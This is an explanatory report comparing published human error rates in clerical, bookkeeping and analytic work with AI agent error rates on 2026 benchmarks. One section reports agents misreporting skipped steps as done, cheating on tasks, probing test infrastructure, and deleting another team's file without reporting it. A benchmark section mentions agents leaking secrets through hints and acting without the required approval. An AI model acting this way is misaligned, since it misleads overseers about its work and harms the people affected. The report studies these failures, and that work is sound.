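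Consistency was worse than robustness. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its five runs that succeeded. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Scores were low across all the models, and the smaller models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones.

The invoice company's runs with and without long email threads could differ by chance alone, so it should repeat both several times. The repeats also help find the cause of errors. If the agent miscodes the same 40 invoices every time, a clearer coding rule may prevent the errors. If it miscodes a different 40 each time, those invoices may not be unusual.

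### When the model changes

Analysts still use the THERP tables from 1983, and people's memory and attention have not changed much since then. Error estimates for an agent can become obsolete overnight, when the vendor replaces the model or someone edits the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues note that an update can alter an agent's reliability in ways that its accuracy doesn't reveal. Skogstad and colleagues expected a worse problem. They assumed that an AI system has to keep learning to reach its full capabilities, and that this learning would quickly make any analysis outdated.

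An agent's error rates have to be measured again whenever its model changes, but this is easy to do. It might take months to establish a new clerk's error rate, whereas an agent can repeat 1,000 test invoices after each change. Boring and colleagues include this kind of requalification in their framework, and suggest that a minor update to a well-tested model may need only a limited set of tests. The list of steps, the severities and the test invoices all remain valid. Retesting is harder for a company that has never put together a set of invoices with known answers.

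### Errors where people don't expect them

HRA analysts can draw on their own experience of which tasks people find difficult, but that experience is a poorer guide to what agents find difficult. Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that models could handle real technical failures yet do worse when an instruction was rephrased. Human Reliability relays an account of an AI system that was asked to find patterns in incident reports and returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents, but the reports only mentioned equipment with glass parts. A reviewer would probably not look for this mistake, because a human analyst would be unlikely to make it.

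Asking the agent which cases it is unsure about doesn't solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. If the invoice company sent only the low-confidence invoices to a clerk, it could miss many of the errors.

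A better approach is to check a random sample, including invoices that look easy, and sort the errors by supplier, format and account to see where they cluster. Taking a few invoices from every supplier would be safer, because a random sample can miss a small cluster entirely. If 50 of the month's 10,000 invoices come from a supplier with an unusual layout and the agent gets them all wrong, a random sample of 200 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them.

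### Work the agent reports but did not do

Human error analysis distinguishes errors from violations. A clerk who forgets to match an invoice to its purchase order makes an error, while one who deliberately skips the match and ticks the box anyway commits a violation. HRA's tables mostly cover people who are trying to do the job properly. Agents also sometimes report steps they skipped as done. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that was given a five-step cyberattack to carry out, succeeded after doing only the first and last steps, and reported completing all five.

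The security startup Gray Swan published rates of cheating by AI agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

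The table shows seven of the 20 models. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
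| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a company can greatly reduce cheating just by choosing a different model. But it can't use these percentages as error rates for invoices, because the scenarios are different and Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers tampering with the scoring and crossing forbidden boundaries.

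An agent's own account of its behaviour is a weak check. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found cheating in all five leading models it put through a set of cybersecurity tests. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Banning a particular shortcut may not be enough. In Kouremetis's experiment, the stricter instructions shifted some of the remaining cheating from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure.

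Agents can also make false reports without taking a shortcut. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses failures in a single agent system and was written by the person who runs it. In the most dangerous type of failure, the language model turned an error into fluent, plausible content for the user. People looking at the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while automated tests and health checks showed nothing wrong during most incidents.

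The invoice company can treat "reported but not done" as a separate kind of error with its own severity, without deciding whether an agent can intend to deceive and therefore commit a violation in the human sense. It can count these errors from the logs of the software the agent uses. Suppose the agent reports 10,000 purchase order matches in a month, but the logs show that it looked up orders for only 9,960 invoices. At least 40 of the reports, or 0.4%, are false. The logs won't reveal an agent that looks up the order and ignores a mismatch, so a clerk still has to redo a sample of the matches by hand.

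## What is known about how often people get this work wrong

An agent's error rate is hard to judge on its own. The natural comparison is the human baseline, which is the error rate of people doing the same work under the same conditions and with the same scoring. An agent that codes 3% of invoices to the wrong account does better than the invoice company's clerks if they miscode 4%, but worse if they miscode 1%.

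Published human error rates exist for some clerical and analytic work. Researchers have often measured how accurately people copy data from forms into databases, mostly in medicine. There is also a fair amount of evidence on spreadsheets, and US government agencies regularly audit their own helplines and benefit offices. There is almost no published evidence on everyday bookkeeping, such as coding costs to accounts.

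### Copying data

The largest collection of figures on data entry comes from clinical research, where staff copy patients' results into a study database. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and converted their results to errors per field. When one person typed data from a structured form, 0.29% of fields were wrong. The rate was 0.14% when two people typed the same form independently and a third resolved the differences.

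The error rate was much higher, 6.57%, for abstraction from medical records, in which someone reads a patient's notes and picks out the values the study needs. Unlike a typist copying from a form, an abstractor has to find the right value and interpret it. Invoice processing involves both kinds of work. Keying the total is like typing from a form, while working out from a vague memo line what the company bought is more like abstraction.

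If a clerk gets 0.29% of fields wrong and errors are independent, about 2.9% of ten-field invoices will contain an error, which is not far from HEART's 4% for the same clerk. At the abstraction rate, 49% of invoices would contain an error.

Error rates in individual studies ranged from 2 to 2,784 per 10,000 fields, even after Garza and colleagues removed nine outliers. For one person typing from a form, the range was 4 to 650. Part of this spread comes from how researchers count errors. Some treat a date as wrong unless it matches exactly, while others allow a few days' difference. Some include fields that staff entered once and the software copied to several places, which makes the rate look lower. According to Garza and colleagues, such choices can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. They also suspect that researchers are more likely to publish low error rates than high ones,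 so the true rates may be higher.

In a smaller study, *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, staff copied 1,100 values from 100 lung-function tests, each about the size of an invoice. They made six errors, a rate of 0.5%, even though they used double entry. Five were typing mistakes, for example in record numbers and dates, and the sixth was the wrong code for a patient's sex. If each error was in a different test, 6% of the tests contained one. With so few errors, the true rate per value could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

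Errors also tend to cluster. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports error rates per value and per participant for four research sites where staff entered everything twice:

| Site | Participants | Values entered | Values with an error | Participants with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangassa | 1,492 | 1,505,300 | 1.5% | 44% |
| Dioro | 1,533 | 1,058,853 | 2.1% | 44% |
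| Gambissara | 1,566 | 1,432,503 | 0.015% | 8% |
| Madina Fall | 1,868 | 1,475,704 | 0.03% | 17% |

At Dangassa, the errors were concentrated in 659 participants, who had an average of 35 each, as might happen if a typist skipped a page or started a form in the wrong place. Each participant had about 1,000 values, so if errors at a rate of 1.5% had been independent, practically every participant would have had at least one. Gambissara used the same system, but its error rate per value was about a hundredth of Dangassa's. A company that borrows a rate from another office could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

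### Spreadsheets and extracted data

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected studies of spreadsheet errors for decades. His paper *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) combines 14 laboratory experiments in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets. On average, 3.9% of cells were wrong. His earlier paper, *What We Know; What We Think* (2008), covers about a thousand laboratory subjects and reports errors in about 51% of their spreadsheets, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

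In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of the errors were in logic, such as using the wrong calculation, 31% were omissions, and 23% were mechanical, such as typing the wrong number or pointing a formula at the wrong cell. Comparing the typed numbers with their source would have missed most of these errors.

Working spreadsheets also contain errors. Panko lists 85 that experts inspected between the early 1990s and 2001, usually for several days each, and they found errors in 94% of them. Three of the spreadsheets also have a reported error rate per cell (1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%), somewhat below the laboratory average. Commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, and companies presumably hire such firms for spreadsheets that are important or already under suspicion. The 94% also includes errors of any size, so it doesn't measure how often a spreadsheet led someone to a wrong decision.

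*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* questions whether laboratory results apply to real offices at all, and points out that nobody has watched people make spreadsheet errors at work. This is a fair objection to using 3.9% as a baseline for a finance department, but a weaker one to the general finding, because inspectors who counted errors in real spreadsheets also found them in a few percent of cells.

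Analysts also extract data for systematic reviews, which gather the results of all the research on a question. They read each paper and copy its methods and results into a table. In *Frequency and Type of Errors in Data Extraction Within Systematic Literature Reviews*, Rice, Roussi and colleagues (2024) examined eight of their own company's reviews, where a second person had checked 96,675 extracted data points. The checker agreed with 85.5% of them.

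The remaining 14.5% covers three kinds of change. In 8.2% of cases, the checker found relevant data that the analyst had left out. In 3.9%, the checker made other changes, such as adding a comment, and in 2.3% the value itself was wrong. The error rate is therefore 2.3% if only wrong values count, about 10.5% if omissions count too, and 14.5% if every change does. Of the papers, 59% had at least one error. Rice and colleagues say that these rates compare favourably with other studies, which found errors in 0.5% to 15% of data points and in 67% to 99% of papers.

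Clerical and analytic mistakes can affect published results. Peter Gøtzsche and his colleagues rechecked two trials from each of 27 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies into one estimate. In 63% of the meta-analyses, the result for at least one of the two trials was noticeably wrong.

### Bookkeeping

Vendors of accounting software often claim that people get 1% to 5% of manual entries wrong, usually without saying who measured this or what counts as an entry. The claim doesn't seem to come from any study of ledger work. Panko gives the same range for simple mental actions such as writing, calculating and programming a line of code, so the vendors may have borrowed it from research of this kind. But copying a number from an invoice is easier than writing code, and the measured error rate for typing from a form is well below 1% per field. If clerks got 1% to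 5% of fields wrong, between 10% and 40% of ten-field invoices would contain an error. The range is more plausible as a rate per invoice.

There seem to be no good published error rates for the harder parts of bookkeeping, such as coding costs, matching invoices to purchase orders and reconciling accounts. Companies regularly find errors in this work but have little reason to publicise them. Their auditors mainly look for misstatements large enough to mislead a reader of the accounts, so they don't usually count every wrong entry or the number of chances to make one.

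The closest substitutes come from US government programmes. Unemployment benefits depend on the wages that employers report for each worker, and federal rules require state agencies to check those reports for a sample of claims. *Workers Denied* (O’Rourke, 2025) found that the recorded wages were correct in more than 85% of paid claims nationally but in only 50% in Georgia. Each claim usually covers a year of wages, so the error rate per payslip could be much lower. Some of the errors also aren't clerical mistakes, such as when an employer wrongly treats a worker as an independent contractor and so reports no wages for them.

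The nearest official figure for errors in bill payment is for the federal workers' compensation programme, which pays injured government employees and their medical bills. According to the Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information*, 2.78% of the programme's spending in the 2025 fiscal year was improper, meaning it should not have been paid or was paid in the wrong amount. The department mentions mis-keyed data as one possible cause, but the figure also includes payments based on missing information about a worker's marriage or pay, and fraud proved in court. It rose in 2025 partly because a court ordered repayment in a fraud case from a decade earlier.

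The programme's reported error rate has depended heavily on how it was measured. From 2004 to 2008, the department reported improper payment rates of 0.02% to 0.25%. It then revised how it estimated them, and since 2014 the rate has been between 2% and 3.6%. The staff's actual error rate is unlikely to have risen that much.

### Answering customers' questions

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In June 2026 it published two audits of how well IRS staff helped taxpayers in 2025.

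For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone* (2026), auditors listened to a random sample of 200 of the nearly 3.8 million calls that the IRS recorded on certain lines between mid-February and mid-May. The representative gave inaccurate information in 14 of them (7%). Because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. In all, 52 calls (26%) fell short because of inaccurate information, long holds, dropped calls or rudeness. A company comparing an agent with its support staff has to decide which of these problems matter, since an agent that never puts anyone on hold could still give wrong answers.

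The second audit found a much higher error rate. For TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026), auditors made 91 unannounced visits to IRS walk-in offices and asked tax questions. They received full assistance on 61 visits, and the answer was wrong on 28 of those (46%). On another 19 visits, staff gave an incomplete or inaccurate answer in a brief exchange, often at the front desk. If we include those, 47 of 80 answers (59%) were inadequate.

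The difference between 7% and 46% probably has more to do with the questions than with the staff. Callers asked their own questions, often about their accounts. The visitors asked one of three set questions about tax law, and 20 of the 28 wrong answers were to the same one. It concerned a newly married taxpayer filing a joint return, who wanted to get their share of any refund after the spouse's previous refund had gone towards an old tax debt. TIGTA warns that it chose the offices partly by where its staff were available, so the 46% can't be applied to all offices.

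Some of the wrong answers also resulted from skipped procedures. IRS rules require walk-in staff to use software that asks questions and then gives the answer, but the auditors saw that staff did not always use it. The IRS treats refusing to use the software as misconduct. In human error analysis terms, at least some of these failures may have been deliberate violations rather than errors, and an audit that scores only the answers can't distinguish the two.

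### Deciding claims

Unemployment insurance has some of the best official data on office decisions. Investigators re-examine a random sample of about 24,000 paid cases a year, according to the Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*. In the 2025 fiscal year, 13.14% of the money paid was improper. Overpayments were 12.65% of the money paid and underpayments were 0.50%, according to the department's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*.

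The rate is a share of money, so it doesn't mean that staff get one decision in eight wrong. Many of the errors come from claimants who misunderstood the rules or employers who answered late or not at all. The Niskanen Center's *How States Can Help Curb UI Overpayments and Improve Efficiency* cites a Department of Labor finding that standard procedures could not detect roughly three-quarters of overpayments. A clerk or agent who followed those procedures perfectly would still have made those payments.

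Investigators measure wrongly refused claims separately, by reviewing the case file and conducting new interviews. O'Rourke reports that 11.26% of refusals for insufficient earnings in 2023 were improper. The rate was 6% where the office had made a single calculation, and 56% where it had recalculated but had not considered wages from outside the standard period. O'Rourke suggests that offices tend to recalculate when the facts are unclear, which would make these the harder cases. An office that gave an agent only the simple claims should therefore compare the agent's error rate with the 6%, because comparing it with the average would make the agent look better than it is.

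Most of California's refusals for low earnings involved an error but still reached the right outcome. Investigators found an error in 97% of the refusals, but only 26% were improper. In most of the others, the office had mishandled a required check of the worker's more recent wages, but the worker would not have qualified anyway.

Missing paperwork can also distort official error rates. According to KFF's *A Look at the Medicaid Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) Program*, 6.1% of spending in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, was improper in 2025, and insufficient documentation accounted for 77.2% of that. Not counting those payments as improper lowers the rate to about 1.4%. Some of them may have been wrong, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

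### Databases for human reliability analysis

HRA specialists have their own collections of error data, but few of the entries concern office work. CORE-DATA, which researchers at the University of Birmingham built in the 1990s, gathers error probabilities from industries such as nuclear power, offshore oil and manufacturing. The NRC's SACADA database records how control-room crews perform in simulator training.

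The NRC's most recent collection, IDHEAS-DATA, draws on published research from many fields and is the one most likely to help with clerical tasks. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 27 tables and reproduces some of the entries, including an error rate of 0.2 for railway operators who start a shift without checking their equipment when nobody has told them to, and 0.5 for dispensing medicine when there is no plan or procedure for the situation.

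Other entries rest on expert judgement. One gives a probability of 0.0016 that operators will dismiss critical data in an emergency, rising to 0.25 if they have already formed a wrong idea of what is happening. Similarly, a clerk who expects a bill from a regular supplier may overlook a new bank account number, but the invoice company cannot learn from either probability how often this happens.

Clerical data is lacking partly because nuclear regulators paid for much of this research. Errors are also easier to count in simulators, where instructors know what the crew should have done and can watch every action. In an office, someone has to redo the work to find out whether it was right. Xiao and colleagues found so little public case data, even for their own field, that they used a language model and experts to generate test cases.

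### Comparing the figures

The table lists the main error rates for each kind of work. The last column gives the period of the data or, where researchers pooled many studies, the period of the papers.

| Task | Unit | Error rate | Source | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing from a form, one person | Field | 0.29% | Garza and colleagues | 1978–2008 |
| Typing from a form, two people independently | Field | 0.14% | Garza and colleagues | 1978–2008 |
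| Abstracting data from medical records | Field | 6.57% | Garza and colleagues | 1978–2008 |
| Building a spreadsheet in a laboratory | Cell | 3.9% | Panko | Up to 2016 |
| Working spreadsheets under inspection | Spreadsheet | 94% | Panko | Up to 2001 |
| Extracting data from papers, wrong values only | Data point | 2.3% | Rice and colleagues | 2022–2023 |
| Extracting data from papers, any error | Paper | 59% | Rice and colleagues | 2022–2023 |
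| Reporting a worker's wages | Claim | Under 15% | O’Rourke | 2023 |
| Paying workers' compensation | Dollar paid | 2.78% | Department of Labor | Fiscal 2025 |
| Answering tax calls | Call | 7% | TIGTA | 2025 |
| Answering set tax questions in person | Visit | 46% | TIGTA | 2025 |
| Paying unemployment benefits | Dollar paid | 13.14% | Department of Labor | Fiscal 2025 |
| Refusing benefits for low earnings | Refusal | 11.26% | O’Rourke | 2023 |

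Ranking these tasks by error rate would be misleading, because the units range from a single field to a whole spreadsheet. Rates per dollar also give large payments more weight, so a few big mistakes could outweigh hundreds of small ones.

Most of the rates also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Rice and colleagues could count only what the checker found. If a checker finds 40 errors but misses one in five, there were 50. Double entry can also miss errors. The West African study reports a final error rate of 0% after a supervisor corrected the differences between the two versions, but if both typists misread a value in the same way, there was no difference to correct. Missing data may be especially easy to overlook. *Summary Page*, a study of clinical research databases, found that omissions were common and unevenly spread through the data.

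Staff can't reliably report how often they make mistakes. Panko argues that people are aware of very few of their own errors and remember the ones they fixed, which leaves them overconfident. A manager's impression that clerks "hardly ever" get an invoice wrong is weak evidence for the same reason.

Some of the data are so old that the work has since changed. Garza and colleagues stopped at 2008 because clinical trials were moving to web-based systems, many of which check values as staff type them. Many accounts departments have changed too. If software reads the easy invoices and clerks handle only those it can't read, the clerks may make more errors per invoice than when they typed everything, even if they are just as careful.

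Error rates also depend on experience. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that data entry error rates in a vaccine trial in the Philippines took six to seven months to stabilise and varied considerably between forms. The THERP handbook also separates novices from experienced staff at about six months. In the part that Panko reproduces, novices are twice as likely as experienced staff to make an error in some conditions, such as high stress, and equally likely in others. A baseline measured on new recruits could therefore make an agent look better than one measured on experienced clerks.

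Finally, most of the research measures only one part of a job. A clerk can key all ten fields of an invoice correctly and still match it to the wrong purchase order or pay it twice. Of the invoice company's eight steps, only reading the fields has a well-measured human error rate. At 0.29% per field, clerks would misread something on about 290 of the month's 10,000 invoices, or 2.9%. Comparing that figure with the share of invoices the agent got wrong anywhere in the eight steps would be unfair to the agent, because the clerks' mistakes in the other seven steps would not count.

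## How often AI agents get the same work wrong

Two studies from the autumn of 2026, one of general office work and one of accounting, gave agents and people the same tasks and scored both by the same rules. Both studies come from Mercor, which licenses datasets of expert-written tasks and so may gain from tests that AI models find difficult.

### A working day among simulated colleagues

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 100 simulated working days. Each day, the agent works at a small fictional organisation in one of 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing. It has email, chat, a calendar and files, and it receives requests from colleagues, who are also language models. The work is mostly easy, such as updating a schedule or sending an email. The hard part is knowing whose approval the agent needs, what it may tell a customer and when to wait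 for someone else.

The 100 tasks have 566 checks in total, each covering one thing the agent must or must not do. A language model marks the checks from a record of the day, and the agent passes a task only if it passes every check. The researchers tested eleven models, nine of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran each task three times. The table shows six of the models at their highest effort.

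| Model | Passed on a single run | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 35.0% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 8.1% |

In one task, the agent acts as a TV programming director and has to rebuild the schedule after a network broadcast displaces a local show. It must tell everyone affected, but it may not offer the show's advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the agents, got everything right on one of its three runs. On the other two it offered the slot too early, and on one of those it then tried to withdraw the offer.

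On average, the agents failed 7.2% of the technical checks, such as whether figures were right, and 30.3% of the organisational ones, which depend on the agent's relationship to other people. They did worst on organisational checks of discretion and fairness, failing 38.7%. Their most common error on these checks was refusing to share a secret but giving it away through hints.

Customer support involves many of the same risks. An agent that promises a refund without authority, or tells a customer that a colleague made a mistake, can do harm even if it updates the customer's record correctly. Making the models reason for longer reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%.

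### Passing once and passing every time

The last column of the table is an example of pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly in all k separate attempts. The column before it shows pass@k, the share it completes correctly at least once in k attempts. The τ-bench paper introduced pass^k because an agent that can do a task may not do it reliably.

If every attempt at every task succeeded with the same probability p, independently of the others, the two measures would be:

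pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-6.2 Astra's average pass rate is 68.2%. If every run had the same independent chance of passing, it would pass 31.7% of tasks all three times and 96.8% at least once. If it always passed some tasks and always failed the others, both figures would be 68.2%. The real figures are between these extremes. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it passed 47 (50.0%) every time, 32 once or twice and 15 never, so it passed 84.0% at least once.

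Judging by how often two runs of the same task agreed, GPT-6.2 Astra had about an 83% chance of passing a task again after passing it once. One successful vendor demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do the task reliably, and the best of several attempts is weaker evidence still.

The invoice company's agent processes 10,000 different invoices a month, each of them once, so the share it gets wrong depends on its single-run rate, not on pass^k. Pass^k matters when work repeats. If a supplier sends a nearly identical invoice every month, the company needs the agent to get it right twelve times in a row over a year.

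### People at the same desk

Barres and colleagues also gave the agents' tasks to 54 American business and finance professionals with five to ten years' experience. The professionals had the same inbox, documents and simulated colleagues as the agents, and the same language model graded their work.

In one part of the study, 21 people each worked through eight workday tasks, four alone and four with an AI assistant. Working alone, they met 39.6% of the checks and passed 6.2% of the tasks. With the assistant, they met 59.6% and passed 24.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra, working by itself, passed 54.0% of the same tasks. But the researchers had picked tasks that models fail mostly because of poor judgement, and eight of the eleven models passed fewer of them than people with an assistant did.

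In the other part, 33 people with an assistant worked on a broader set of 28 tasks. They passed 19.8% of their workdays, while GPT-6.2 Astra passed 76.9%. The people met significantly fewer checks than eight of the models and about as many as the other three.

The next table compares failure rates by type of check on 27 tasks. The figures for people combine workdays with and without the assistant.

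| Type of check | People | Average of eleven agents | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 31% | 5% | 2% |
| Organisational, except discretion and fairness | 47% | 26% | 5% |
| Discretion and fairness | 44% | 43% | 20% |

The agents' lead over the people is largest on technical checks, but on discretion the average agent does no better than they do. Only the strongest agent is clearly ahead on all three.

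The test conditions favoured the agents, as Barres and colleagues acknowledge. The professionals had just arrived at an unfamiliar company, and the simulated clock ran at eight times normal speed, so a working day lasted at most an hour. The clock advanced half a minute for each agent turn, however much the agent read. The professionals' assistant, GPT-6 Astra, was an older model and couldn't open spreadsheets or documents.

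When the researchers asked about 286 checks that people had missed, the participants said they would definitely or probably have met 204 of them in their own jobs. This is plausible, because they would know their colleagues and have more time. But they were poor judges of their own work, overestimating their scores by 27 percentage points on average, and their estimates were unrelated to their actual scores. In 79 cases, participants claimed to have done what a check required, but a review of their action logs found the marking entirely wrong in only two and the check itself unfair in four.

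### Bookkeeping

Mercor's other study is closer to the work of an accounts department. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience each attempted four tasks from a monthly close, the process of finalising a company's books for the month. They had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table. They scored about 37% on average, with individual scores from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. It finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

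The accountants' 63% failure rate shouldn't be taken as the error rate for their everyday work. The tasks are simplified versions of ones that experts had designed to defeat AI models, and a single overlooked number could ruin the score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The accountants also couldn't consult colleagues and didn't know the company. The agent's 20 perfect attempts cover only four tasks and are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence).

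The full benchmark behind these tasks is much harder for agents. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in July on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. Experts wrote the criteria for a correct answer, an average of 13.7 per task. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Each model attempted every task eight times. No model completed more than 21.5% of the tasks correctly at least once, or more than 2.6% correctly all eight times. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model ever gave a fully correct answer.

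Scores have risen since then. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists a best score of 71.5% of criteria met, but the benchmark now has 100 tasks, so some of the rise may come from the change in tasks. The benchmark also isn't independent, because Mercor built it with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent.

Accounting software firms also publish benchmarks, which need even more caution because the firms sell alternatives to the models they test. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports a test in which general-purpose models, outsourced accountants and Digits' own product classified the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses. A panel of accountants decided the correct answers. The best general-purpose model was right 81% of the time, or 87% with extra tools and instructions, compared with 97.8% for Digits' product.

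Five general-purpose models beat the outsourced accountants, but Digits doesn't give the accountants' score. The best model got 13% wrong even with extra tools, so the accountants must have got more than that wrong, and probably more than 19%. These rates are far above the 4% we assumed for the invoice company's agent when it codes costs to accounts. At 13%, the agent would miscode 1,300 invoices a month.

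DualEntry, another accounting software firm, tests models on 101 tasks and marks each answer right or wrong. The best reported score rose from 66.0% in March (Chun, 2026, *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*) to 84.2% in August, for Grok 4.5 (Abaza, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*).

Some of this apparently rapid progress may come from changes to the test. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 19.8% in March, but Chun gives it 39.8% on supposedly the same tasks in a separate article for CFO.com. An old model's score wouldn't double on its own, so DualEntry probably changed the questions, the instructions or the marking. DualEntry reports no score for people. The most useful finding is that models that did reasonably well on accounting questions often failed at reconciling bank statements and closing the month.

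Academic researchers have built accounting tests too, but Benchek and colleagues argue that no earlier test covers everyday bookkeeping at scale. Avenza Cloud at least discloses the weaknesses of its test. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated the tax records of fictional Brazilian companies, planted two defects in each and asked agents to find them. A fixed set of rules could detect one defect, while finding the other required judgement.

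Gemini Hydrogen found both defects in 57.8% of its 90 runs. In the rest, it used all 60 of its allowed actions without reporting anything. An ordinary rules program caught 93.3% of the defects it was designed to detect and none of the others. Theodoro and Theodoro treat these results as exploratory because the agents could open a file containing hints about the defects. The hints should have made the task easier, yet the agent still missed many errors that simple software would have caught.

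### Analysis

Agents' error rates in financial analysis are also high, although the tasks are much longer than processing an invoice. *DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) tested agents on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. For each task, the agent received a request and about 19 files, and was graded on an average of 84 expert criteria covering its result, how it worked and its judgement. The best of 22 configurations, which used GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria, but the differences among the top four were not statistically significant.

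The best models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found important evidence and didn't act on it. Benchek and colleagues saw something similar in bookkeeping when they classified 74 failures by the three strongest models. Errors of reasoning made up between 59% and 79% of each model's failures, and none of the 74 came from misusing a tool. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds. As with people's spreadsheets, comparing an agent's numbers with their sources would miss many of its mistakes.

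Agents have improved at shorter professional tasks this year. According to *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and law, the best agent in January passed 24.0% of tasks on one attempt. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Mercor has revised the benchmark since January and may also have changed how it calculates the score. CoworkerBench is a cleaner comparison because its researchers ran older models on the same tasks. On a single run, GPT-5.5, from April, passed 20.3% of workdays, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, passed 68.2%. A measured error rate may therefore be badly out of date within months.

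Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* argues that high scores on these benchmarks would mean people delegate more tasks to AI, but would not show that AI could do a whole job from start to finish.

### Why benchmark rates are not error rates at work

Benchmark designers choose difficult tasks, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between models. Benchek and colleagues selected tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly. Barres and colleagues started with 3,354 candidate tasks and kept 100 that at least one of four models had failed at least once.

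A real workload contains many easy cases. Suppose 9,500 of the invoice company's 10,000 invoices are ordinary and the agent gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 500 are awkward and it gets 40% of those wrong. It makes mistakes on 95 + 200 = 295 invoices, or just under 3%. A benchmark built only from the awkward invoices would show a 40% error rate. Both figures are correct, but converting one to the other requires knowing the mix of invoices.

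Strict marking also raises the rate. In CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra failed about 8% of its checks but 31.8% of its workdays, because one failed check was enough to fail the day. Some of the failed checks would hardly matter in practice. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes ThinkingBox-Bench, a customer and employee support benchmark with 516 tasks in fields such as car insurance and hotel bookings. An agent passes only if the final records match a reference version, so it fails if it makes the right decision but records it with a non-standard value. The invoice company would treat that as a minor formatting error, unless the value stopped a payment.

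Benchek and colleagues' benchmark uses a language model to mark answers, and the marker makes mistakes. Judged against the majority view of three experts, it wrongly rejected 21 of 820 criteria that the answers met, or 2.6%. A typical task has ten criteria, so if these mistakes were independent, a perfect answer would have a 23% chance of failing at least one criterion, and a flawless agent would pass all eight attempts at such a task only 13% of the time. The marker probably tends to repeat the same mistakes, so the real effect on pass^8 should be smaller. Either way, marking errors can't explain a best score of 2.6%, though scores that require perfection every time are very sensitive to them.

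Other features of benchmarks make agents look better than they would at work. The language model that marked CoworkerBench was somewhat lenient. In a review of earlier runs, two human reviewers agreed with each other on every check for 73 runs that the model had passed, and they failed eight of those runs. Most tests also cover only one day or one monthly close, so a mistake cannot carry over into the next month's books.

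Benchmark designers rarely score people the same way they score agents. An agent that fails 31.8% of workdays would look about a hundred times worse than a typist who gets 0.29% of fields wrong, but most of that difference could come from the unit and the choice of tasks.

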